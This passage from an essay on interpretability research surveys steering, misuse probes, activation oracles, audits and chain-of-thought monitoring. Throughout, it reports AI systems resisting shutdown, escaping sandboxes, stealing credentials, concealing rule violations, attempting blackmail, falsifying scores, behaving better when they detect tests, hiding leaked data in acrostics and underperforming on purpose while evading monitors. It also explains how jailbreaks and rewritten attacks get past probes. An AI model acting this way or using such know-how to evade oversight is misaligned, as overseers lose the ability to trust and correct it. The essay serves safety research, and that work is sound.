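All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The effect on its behaviour depended on the vector and on the test.

| Test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour, steered | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | 0% | 8–9% with the most effective vectors; 0–5% with most | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% |
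| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

Google DeepMind's summary gives the rates as 0% before steering and roughly 8% after. These figures are correct for the honeypots, but 8% is the highest of 14 results on the test where steering had the clearest effect. The team also writes that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic attributes only part of the model's improvement to its recognition of tests, and the table supports this weaker claim. In the scenarios about financial crimes, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time and still never misbehaved, with or without steering.

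The steered model did no worse than the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic finds reassuring, but the comparison is weak because it rests on 100 prompts. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, so the honeypot results can't reliably distinguish the two models. The results on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 did far worse, are better evidence of improvement.

Steering itself could have caused the misbehaviour. As its main control, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength and saw no misaligned actions, so strong steering in an arbitrary direction probably isn't enough to cause them. But the vectors from contrasting prompts had different lengths, so the control doesn't match them exactly, and Google DeepMind reports that one of these vectors worked best. A vector could also mix evaluation awareness with something like ethical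 caution, so that subtracting it removes both. This is less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct, but Anthropic can't rule it out.

Steering may also have made the model less thoughtful. In one honeypot, the steered model did its routine tasks and then deleted files that would have incriminated it, without the deliberation that normally comes first. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been taking every available action, or that its reasoning may have deteriorated.

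The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to see whether the features affect behaviour without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly, though better than chance. They apparently play some part in normal behaviour but explain little of it.

A cleaner check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes work on model organisms trained to act differently under evaluation. Researchers can see whether steering such a model brings out the behaviour they trained into it or produces something new.

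Whatever the mechanism, the steered model's misbehaviour was fairly ordinary. In longer automated audits it mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue aims of its own. In one, it used customer data marked "do not use" to train another model, while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic still judged Sonnet 4.5 very likely to be among the most trustworthy models released so far. The steering result made the perfect score less impressive and led Anthropic to recommend white-box audits as a standard part of safety testing before release.

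### White-box analysis in later system cards

Anthropic has continued these analyses, but evaluation awareness still interferes with them. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from its scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. It explains in the system card, in a passage quoted by Willison, that the model often remarked on being tested and probably recognised the tests at other times too. Anthropic based that decision mainly on what the model wrote and didn't need to examine its internals.

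Anthropic used SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It also repeated several evaluations, including one on knowledge of biology, while steering against evaluation awareness. Steering modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offered two interpretations, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might be easier to misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or checking whether it is being tested might be one way it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check during real attempts and refuse those too.

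Mowshowitz thought testing which is right shouldn't be hard. He also noted that, by some measures, steering had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. If so, a small increase in misbehaviour could mean that the model is well behaved, or that the steering failed to convince it that the situation was real.

White-box work took up a larger part of the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The system card has a section on monitoring the model's activations at scale during reinforcement learning. Early versions of the model escaped from sandboxes, stole credentials and covered up rule violations. According to *Overview*, an independent summary of the card, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these incidents. *White-Box Interpretability*, by the same summariser, lists other features, with labels such as "avoiding suspicion"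 and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

This is useful evidence for a question that Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability can answer, whether a model that did something bad was scheming or confused, but it depends on how the features are labelled. A feature that responds to concealment may show that the model is planning to hide something, or only that it recognises hiding when it occurs, as with Segerie's example of a feature for guns. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview* quotes the card's figure that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model considered whether it was in a test but didn't say so. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity capabilities, not because of these findings.

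According to commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which followed within days, deception increased more than it had in any earlier model when Anthropic suppressed the model's sense of being tested. Anthropic reportedly called this moderately concerning and released the model anyway.

In June 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognizes these actions as wrong while taking them. This affects the choice of remedy, because teaching a model a rule requires different training from getting it to follow a rule it already recognizes. The model again showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always state in its output. Claude Sonnet 5 also remarked on tests much more often than earlier models did.

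These findings have mostly affected how much Anthropic trusts its behavioural tests. That is a real use, but meeting Orgad and colleagues' standard would take evidence that the findings changed decisions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

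### Probes in production

Probes that screen for misuse are the clearest practical success, and they require much less understanding than the work above. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use them, mainly because they take far less computation than having a second language model read everything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

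Their system at Anthropic looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole conversations, whereas the probe has to judge each token as the model writes it. A harmful conversation may begin with harmless text, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of that too. The researchers therefore average the probe's score over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ, and weight the loss at each position t by

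wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. Positions where the probe sees nothing wrong get almost no weight, so it isn't penalised for calling a harmless opening harmless. If it is confident of harm in a conversation that contains none, that mistake gets a high weight.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Sonnet 4.5 in *shadow deployment*, where a system runs in parallel without affecting users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier run on every exchange. The original *Constitutional Classifiers*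 (2025), which used no probes, had added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an additional 0.38% of conversations.

The gain in security is less certain than the saving. Paid attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between three and four, so the lower count could partly be luck. The probe also made different mistakes from the classifiers that read text, even though it learned from the same kind of data, so combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers.

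In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can look very similar to legitimate security work. The table compares two of their probes with Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

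| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in very long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
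| Simple linear probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens are among 900,000 harmless ones, they have only about 0.01% of the weight in the average. The selected probe calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so the amount of harmless text around an attack matters much less. Kramár and colleagues also fixed the problem by training on very long prompts, but that required 22 times the resources.

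The selected probe does roughly as well as the language models and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Error is again lowest when the two methods are combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error are wide. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would flag about 70 harmless prompts for every attack it caught, which makes it unsuitable for blocking users by itself.

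These probes support the claim that partial understanding is enough, at least for this task, because building them didn't require knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack. But the rewritten attacks got past the selected probe more than 40% of the time, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The results have still informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini.

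### Explanations in words

Some investigations don't need activations at all, such as Google DeepMind's study of the Gemini model that resisted being shut down. Once the chain of thought had suggested a possible cause, the team looked for a minimal change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. This tested the suspected cause instead of relying on the model's word, since removing the wrong cause from the prompt shouldn't help. The result explains one behaviour in one setting, and the method works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 suggest that recognition of a test can influence a model without appearing in its text.

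*Activation oracles* are meant for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. In their example, a model has learned a game in which it hints at a secret word, "tree", without saying it. The oracle identifies both the game and the word from the model's activations. It was trained on other tasks, such as predicting the text before or after a set of activations, and the researchers found that more varied training made the oracles better at answering new questions.

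An oracle's answers are hard to check, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that. It would then get many questions right without revealing anything an auditor couldn't learn by reading the conversation. Even the secret word is an imperfect test, because a good reader might guess "tree" from the hints. A fair comparison would give the same hints to a language model without access to the activations.

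AuditBench comes closer to such a test, because the agent has to do better with an oracle than without one. Oracles were among the best white-box tools in the benchmark. They beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and agents using them found the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs. But the oracle's output needed several rounds of filtering before it was useful to the agent.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can produce made-up explanations, which is a related problem. An auditor who uses either tool to get ideas can test each idea with further prompts and lose only the time spent on false ones. Using the tools as monitors is riskier because nobody checks every report. A made-up report of bad intent would cause a false alarm, and a dangerous activation would go unnoticed if the tool described it as harmless.

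### Ruling problems out

In each of these cases, the researchers could confirm a problem once they had found it, without understanding the rest of the model. Finding nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden flaw is p before an audit, and that the audit finds such flaws with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is

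p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 50%, the probability falls only to 44% with AuditBench's average success rate on its hardest models (22.2%). It falls to 12% with the best tool's success rate on the easiest models (86.6%). Auditors of a real model don't know which success rate applies, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their training methods best represents future frontier models.

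Behavioural tests can also miss misbehaviour when the model treats them as real. A model that misbehaved in 3% of situations like Anthropic's honeypots would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 of them. Examining the model's internals gives limited further assurance, partly because an SAE can't detect a feature that is missing from its dictionary. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that grew during Sonnet 4.5's training, but warned that its experiments were "far from airtight".

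An earlier version of Anthropic's misuse filter used two text classifiers and no probe. Paid attackers made 569,000 attempts and found no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. Experts outside the programme then found some, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. None of the researchers here offers such a guarantee, and the sensible alternative is to measure how often a method finds deliberately planted flaws. Those rates may be too optimistic, because planting a flaw by fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, while a flaw that emerged gradually during training could be more widespread and harder to find.

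## Do fundamental findings lead to applications later?

Bau and Ngo both think that researchers who work out of curiosity, with no use in mind, still make discoveries that lead to useful tools, and that people couldn't have reached those tools by aiming at them. Interpretability is now old enough to check both claims against its history, as long as one also asks whether a tool's inventors needed the discovery or would have built much the same thing without it.

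### Word arithmetic

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and two colleagues at Microsoft examined the vectors that a language model had learned for words. They noticed that the difference between two vectors often had a consistent meaning. If they took the vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", the result was close to "queen". (The usual test doesn't allow the three starting words as answers. Without this rule, the closest word is often still "king".)

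Two years later, Alec Radford and colleagues cited this result and tried the same arithmetic on a network that generates faces. Smiling woman minus neutral woman plus neutral man gave a smiling man. In 2023, Alex Turner and others used a similar method on the language model GPT-2 XL as it generated text. They subtracted its activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and added the difference to the residual stream, which made the text more affectionate. The word analogies therefore led fairly clearly to steering vectors, although in 2013 nobody was planning to use the analogies to control chatbots.

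The connection to probes is weaker. Two of the earliest studies in Barez and colleagues' history of probing, both from 2015, looked for information in word vectors, and companies began running misuse probes on their models about ten years later. But a linear classifier is one of the first things anyone would try on a list of numbers, so the probes would probably exist even without the "king" and "queen" finding about word vectors.

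Barez and colleagues' history goes back further and includes Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on networks that spread a concept over many units. The more discoveries lead up to a tool, the less credit any one of them deserves for it.

### Superposition and the audits

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied tiny networks trained on artificial data, far from any practical application. Researchers then trained SAEs on small language models and later on one of Anthropic's commercial models. Two and a half years after the paper, auditors used an SAE to help uncover a model's hidden objective.

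This application came quickly, but that doesn't show that nobody could have planned it. Researchers studied superposition partly because they hoped that a full list of features would make models safer. The work produced a tool, as they had planned, but they were too optimistic about what it would do. It is a search tool that gives auditors ideas, and in AuditBench it helped little on average.

Researchers could also have arrived at SAEs without the theory of superposition. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code for photographs of nature resembles the responses of cells in the visual cortex. SAEs come from this sparse-coding tradition, and Olshausen was among the researchers who applied sparse dictionaries to a transformer in 2021, a year before the toy models. The toy models gave people a reason to expect the method to work, which presumably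 made it easier to justify the cost of training very large SAEs.

### Editing facts

Orgad and colleagues trace ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method for editing single facts, to Geva's view of MLP layers as memories. Meng, Bau and two others, who developed ROME, began with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and then restored single activations to see which ones brought it back. Restoring activations from the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name was especially effective.

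ROME then changes one of these layers. Let W be the layer's second matrix, k the key that the layer computes for "Eiffel Tower", and v a value that would make the model answer "Rome". The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records which directions keys usually take in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now returns the new fact. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change away from directions that other keys use often, so that other facts change as little as possible.

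However, Bau and others had already edited image generators with an update of this kind in 2020, a few months before Geva and colleagues published their finding. The idea that a matrix can store pairs of keys and values goes back to 1972. Geva's work made it natural to try the method on a transformer's MLP layers, but the method already existed.

If ROME works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers that causal tracing identifies for that fact. Peter Hase and three colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no relation between tracing results and editing success. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result did. They also tried several other versions of the editing task, such as erasing a fact instead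 of replacing it. Tracing results were related to success in only one of them, and even there the choice of layer mattered far more.

This doesn't refute the memory view, because an edit in one layer can override what another layer stores. But it does mean that an explanation can lead researchers to a working method without accounting for why the method works. ROME is therefore weaker evidence for the practical value of understanding than it would be if the explanation accounted for its success.

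The method is also less useful than it first appeared. In 2023 Geva and others found that edited models often fail to update related facts and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. Orgad and colleagues still list targeted repairs among the most actionable results of interpretability, but describe them as "not yet fully practical".

### Induction heads as a design test

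Potts says the discovery of induction heads led to two architectures, H3 and Based. The papers that introduced this family of models support this claim, with some qualifications.

A *state space model* reads text while updating a running state of fixed size, so it needs less computation on long texts than a transformer, whose attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. Early state space models were worse than transformers at language. In 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used two artificial tasks to investigate why. In one, named after induction heads, the model must recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the text. A transformer solved it perfectly, while the better of two existing state space models got about a third of the answers right.

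They then designed H3 to have the missing ability. One part passes each token to the next position, which links the token to its successor, and another stores these pairs across the whole text. The two heads of the induction circuit have much the same roles. H3 solved the task and came close to a transformer's performance on ordinary web text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer.

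Their other task, *associative recall*, tests a very similar skill and comes from older research on memory in neural networks. Based owes at least as much to that research. In the work that led to it, Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues attributed 82% of the gap in language modelling between attention and alternatives that need less computation to recalling information from earlier in the text. Designers might have found this weakness through associative recall alone, but research on induction heads showed that trained transformers rely on the skill, which gave designers a reason to build it into the alternatives.

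Of the four lines, this one fits Ngo's argument best. The researchers who described induction heads wanted to know how models learn from their prompts, and their work helped people who were designing a different kind of network. Segerie also used this example to warn that interpretability can make models more capable.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Bau recommends a 2025 study by Lisa Schut and colleagues as an example of interpretability that extends what people know. They studied AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which had learned by playing against itself and so might have learned concepts that no human knew. They searched its activations for directions that separate the positions AlphaZero plays toward from those it evaluates and rejects. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and a weaker version of the program improved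 after training on examples of it.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and solved a new set. All four did better on the new set. Each player was compared with their own earlier score, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. A better puzzle score also doesn't show that the players would win more games.

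The result is still remarkable, because the program learned without human games and could not explain its play. It depends on the basic finding that networks represent concepts as directions. But the project aimed at this use from the start. It therefore belongs in what Stokes calls Pasteur's quadrant, and it supports the case for planned research at least as much as the case for unplanned research.

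### A workspace inside Claude

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper starts from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is unconscious. According to this theory, people can report a piece of information and reason with it only once it enters a small shared "workspace" that many brain systems can read. The researchers investigated whether anything in a language model plays this role. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

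Since people can usually put conscious thoughts into words, the researchers looked for activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, is a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The fraction is the effect of a tiny change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t on the stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one (t′). E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which filters out how any one text happens to use a concept. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores the way the model does at its last layer produces a ranked list of words. An older tool, the *logit lens*, leaves out J_ℓ and treats the activation as if it were already in the final layer. It works less reliably in early layers.

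The lists contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in the lists partway through the layers, and when the researchers replaced its direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several computations apparently use the same representation.

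Only a small part of the model's activity has this role. The J-lens directions made up about 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's representation. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. Swapping only the J-lens part of the representation put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest at the same strength. When they suppressed the workspace, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

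The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense. Misbehaviour that has become automatic through practice might also bypass the workspace. Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

#### Has any audit used it?

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on several safety problems. In a scenario that gives the model a reason to blackmail someone, the lens's lists for Sonnet 4.5 included "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Removing the directions for such words cut the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test from 71% to 3%, and the number of runs with attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Anthropic had earlier found a similar result by steering the same model.

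They also examined the model with a planted objective from the 2025 auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in those of an unmodified model. The logit lens showed neither word. However, the researchers already knew which words to count, while the teams in the auditing game had to discover the objective.

Some of the paper's cases come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model falsified a performance score, and the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output as the model typed the numbers. These cases apply the lens to transcripts from the audit, which doesn't establish that the auditors relied on it. The evidence is clearer for natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues,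 2026) reports that they helped to diagnose the model's behaviour during that audit.

Anthropic has since made white-box tools part of how it scores its audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with "interpretability tools" reviewed transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of them the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The description doesn't name the tools, so it is unclear whether they included the J-lens.

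#### A training method from the theory

The paper's other application follows from its theory. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. To test this, the researchers collected unfinished tasks by Claude Haiku 4.5, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied Anthropic's written principles, never on better behaviour in the tasks.

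They then tested the model without asking it to reflect, and scored it from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (openly deceptive). In reports on work where an agent had invented a software bug, its score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

When the researchers removed directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the trained model's score on the invented bugs went back up to 0.22, so nearly all the gain had depended on those directions. The role-play results are less clear because the removal also made the untrained model worse. Its score rose from 0.38 to 0.48, while the trained model's rose to 0.23. The difference between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so the directions leave about three-quarters of it unexplained. A developer would also want to know how the method compares with ordinary training on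 examples of honest behaviour.

Still, it's a good example of a theory suggesting something few people would have tried otherwise. The researchers who made the discovery looked for uses straight away and reported them in the same paper. This supports basic research, but not the idea that nobody can foresee its uses.

### Citations, reviewers and patents

*From Insights to Actions* (2024) is the most systematic attempt to measure how often fundamental findings in interpretability lead to applications, which individual histories can't show. Marius Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences on language processing, surveyed 138 researchers, and read 556 papers to see how they used earlier findings. They found that other researchers often cite interpretability and analysis work and say it matters for progress, and that many new methods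 build on it. But the most influential papers outside the area tend to cite its findings without being driven by them.

This is compatible with the more pessimistic summary that Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, gave of the study. But the study covers much more than mechanistic work, and we can't tell from a citation whether the later researchers needed the earlier finding. They might cite a paper on induction heads because it inspired a design, or because reviewers would expect the citation.

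Reviewers for the 2025 workshop on actionability at the machine-learning conference ICML flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The figure should be lower than it would be elsewhere, because people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work is actionable. But a submission counted as flagged if even one reviewer objected, which pushes the figure up. It also doesn't measure whether the other papers changed anyone's decisions.

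Better data exist for science as a whole. Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) followed 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced papers that later patents cited, so most of the practical influence was indirect. The researchers also found no systematic difference between basic and applied grants in how likely patents were to cite the resulting work.

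That result contradicts the view that basic research is a luxury with few practical results, but it does not support the view that most practical results come from basic research. Medicine also has a large industry whose employees read the literature looking for products. Only a handful of companies could use interpretability results on frontier models, so a useful finding in interpretability may be more likely to go unused.

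Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) counted the citation steps between papers and patents. They found that 80% of papers with at least one citation connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected to an earlier paper, usually in two to four steps. A connection that long is weak evidence that the invention depended on the paper. A more informative finding is that papers that patents cite directly, and patents that cite papers directly, have more impact within their own domains than those further away. This fits Stokes's view that understanding and use can support each other, though it may also be that everyone, including inventors, cites excellent papers more.

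### Hindsight

Potts warns against dismissing research areas. He lists fields that people once considered irrelevant: theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, number theory before modern encryption, information theory before digital communication, and neural networks until recently. Information theory is an odd choice, since Claude Shannon developed it at a telephone company's laboratory. The list supports his modest conclusion that confident dismissals are often wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often obscure work leads to applications, because it leaves out the fields that stayed obscure.

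Lists of success stories can be misleading. Suppose that 1,000 basic projects each have a 2% chance of leading to something useful, and 100 applied projects each have a 10% chance. On average, 20 basic projects and 10 applied projects will succeed. Two-thirds of the successes will then come from basic research, even though each applied project was five times as likely to succeed.

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and others found neurons that track quotation marks and line length, which was as surprising at the time as the discoveries of word arithmetic and induction heads. Those two discoveries come up in these debates, but advocates of basic research seldom mention the neurons, presumably because they, unlike the other two, didn't lead to a well-known tool.

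A fair test would start with the findings rather than their applications. Researchers could take every interpretability paper from one year, such as 2021, and have people who don't know the later history sort them into fundamental and applied work by immediate aim. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as an application and how many years to allow. They would ask the inventors of each application what they would have done without the finding. They would then divide the number of successes in each group by the amount of work that went into it, including papers that led to no application.

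The claim that nobody can foresee the uses of a finding needs a separate, easier test. Researchers could write down now which of this year's findings they expect to have a use in five years and what it will be, much as Casper did for a single paper in 2024. If their forecasts did no better than chance, Ngo's argument against demanding a theory of change would be much stronger. If experts could predict which findings would be useful, it would make sense to ask them before choosing projects. The results would come too late for anyone who expects dangerous systems within five years, but papers from 2021 are old enough to check for uses now.

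## Time, future models and the division of effort

Even if researchers knew how often fundamental findings lead to applications, they would still have to decide whether they can wait for those applications. That depends on how much time they have, whether their findings will apply to later models, and how much of the research will soon be done by AI systems.

### Is there time to wait?

Forecasts for AGI range from the next few years to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it differently. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team set its window at two to five years, so the start of that window is now about a year away.

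An illustration with invented numbers shows why the date matters. Suppose a fundamental project and an applied project cost the same amount of work. The fundamental project has a 5% chance of a payoff of 100, but other people need eight years to turn the result into something useful. The applied project has a 50% chance of a payoff of 4 within a year. Let q be the chance that eight years remain, and assume that at least one year does. The expected payoffs are then

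fundamental: 0.05 × 100 × q = 5q

applied: 0.5 × 4 = 2

so the fundamental project is better only if q is above 40%. Someone who gives q as 30% should choose the applied project, because 1.5 is less than 2. The fundamental project loses here even though its eight years fit within the ten that Google DeepMind's team allows.

Suppose that AI systems do most of the follow-up work and cut the eight years to three. The threshold is still 40%, but it now applies to the chance that three years remain. If the same person puts that chance at 65%, the fundamental project is worth 3.25 and is clearly the better choice.

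The result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which is the one people know least about. At 10%, the fundamental project breaks even with only a 20% chance of having enough time. At 2%, it can at best break even, however much time there is.

Automation could also bring dangerous systems closer. If it sped up AI development as much as it sped up the follow-up work, the chance of finishing in time would go back to 30%, and the applied project would again be the better choice. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, which would be even worse for safety. It argues that this is because capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering than on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and calls it highly uncertain. But companies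 are trying to automate research, and the post cites OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In spring 2026, the researcher David Demitri Africa projected how long a task AI agents would be able to complete by April 2027, measured by the time it takes a person. He projected about two and a half days if this length kept doubling every seven months, four to five days in his middle case, and 15 to 18 days if it doubled every 90 days. In the middle case, researchers could give agents open-ended experiments by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle. That would shorten the eight years in the example, though probably not to three.

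### Findings that have outlasted their models

Gao prefers understanding partly because he expects it to still apply to future models that look very different. The field's history supports this expectation for general findings. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 1991, Jeffrey Elman studied a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. He looked for the *principal components* of its internal states, the directions along which they vary most. More than thirty years later, researchers on the assistant persona project found that the persona direction was the first principal component of their data. The idea that directions in activation space carry meaning has also held for word vectors, image generators and transformers. These designs differ so much that it would be surprising if the idea failed completely for the next one.

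Detailed results are less likely to last. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit belong to GPT-2 Small, so anyone studying another model has to search for their counterparts. An SAE's dictionary describes the activations of one model, so a new model usually needs a new SAE. Findings about induction heads fall in between. An architecture without attention can't have these heads, but the designers of H3 still used what people had learned about their function. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

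Proxy tasks have a similar weakness, because researchers can only test methods on models that exist. Google DeepMind's team considers it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. But the team was too unsure what such models would look like to study the problem productively, and it usually recommends waiting when the available proxy tasks are very limited. This is reasonable for one team, but if every team waits, no method will be ready when such models are built.

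### Astra's chain of thought

Reading the chain of thought is one of the first methods Google DeepMind's team tries, and it was enough to suggest why a Gemini model resisted shutdown. This method works because reasoning models write much of their reasoning in ordinary language and have had little control over how they do so. In March 2026, OpenAI presented this lack of control as good for safety in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

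Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company's new model was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought. In the tests, a second model read Astra's work and answered questions about it, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. The score is essentially

(share of real cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

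so a monitor that flags everything gets zero. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote more, the difference mostly disappeared. In one set of health questions it didn't: something the testers had changed in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change.

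Astra's actions, however, were easier to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra cheated less skilfully. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions.

Two other findings are more worrying for anyone who relies on the method. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote, and when OpenAI told it to do badly on a test without getting caught, it could evade the monitors. But OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning should still leave traces.

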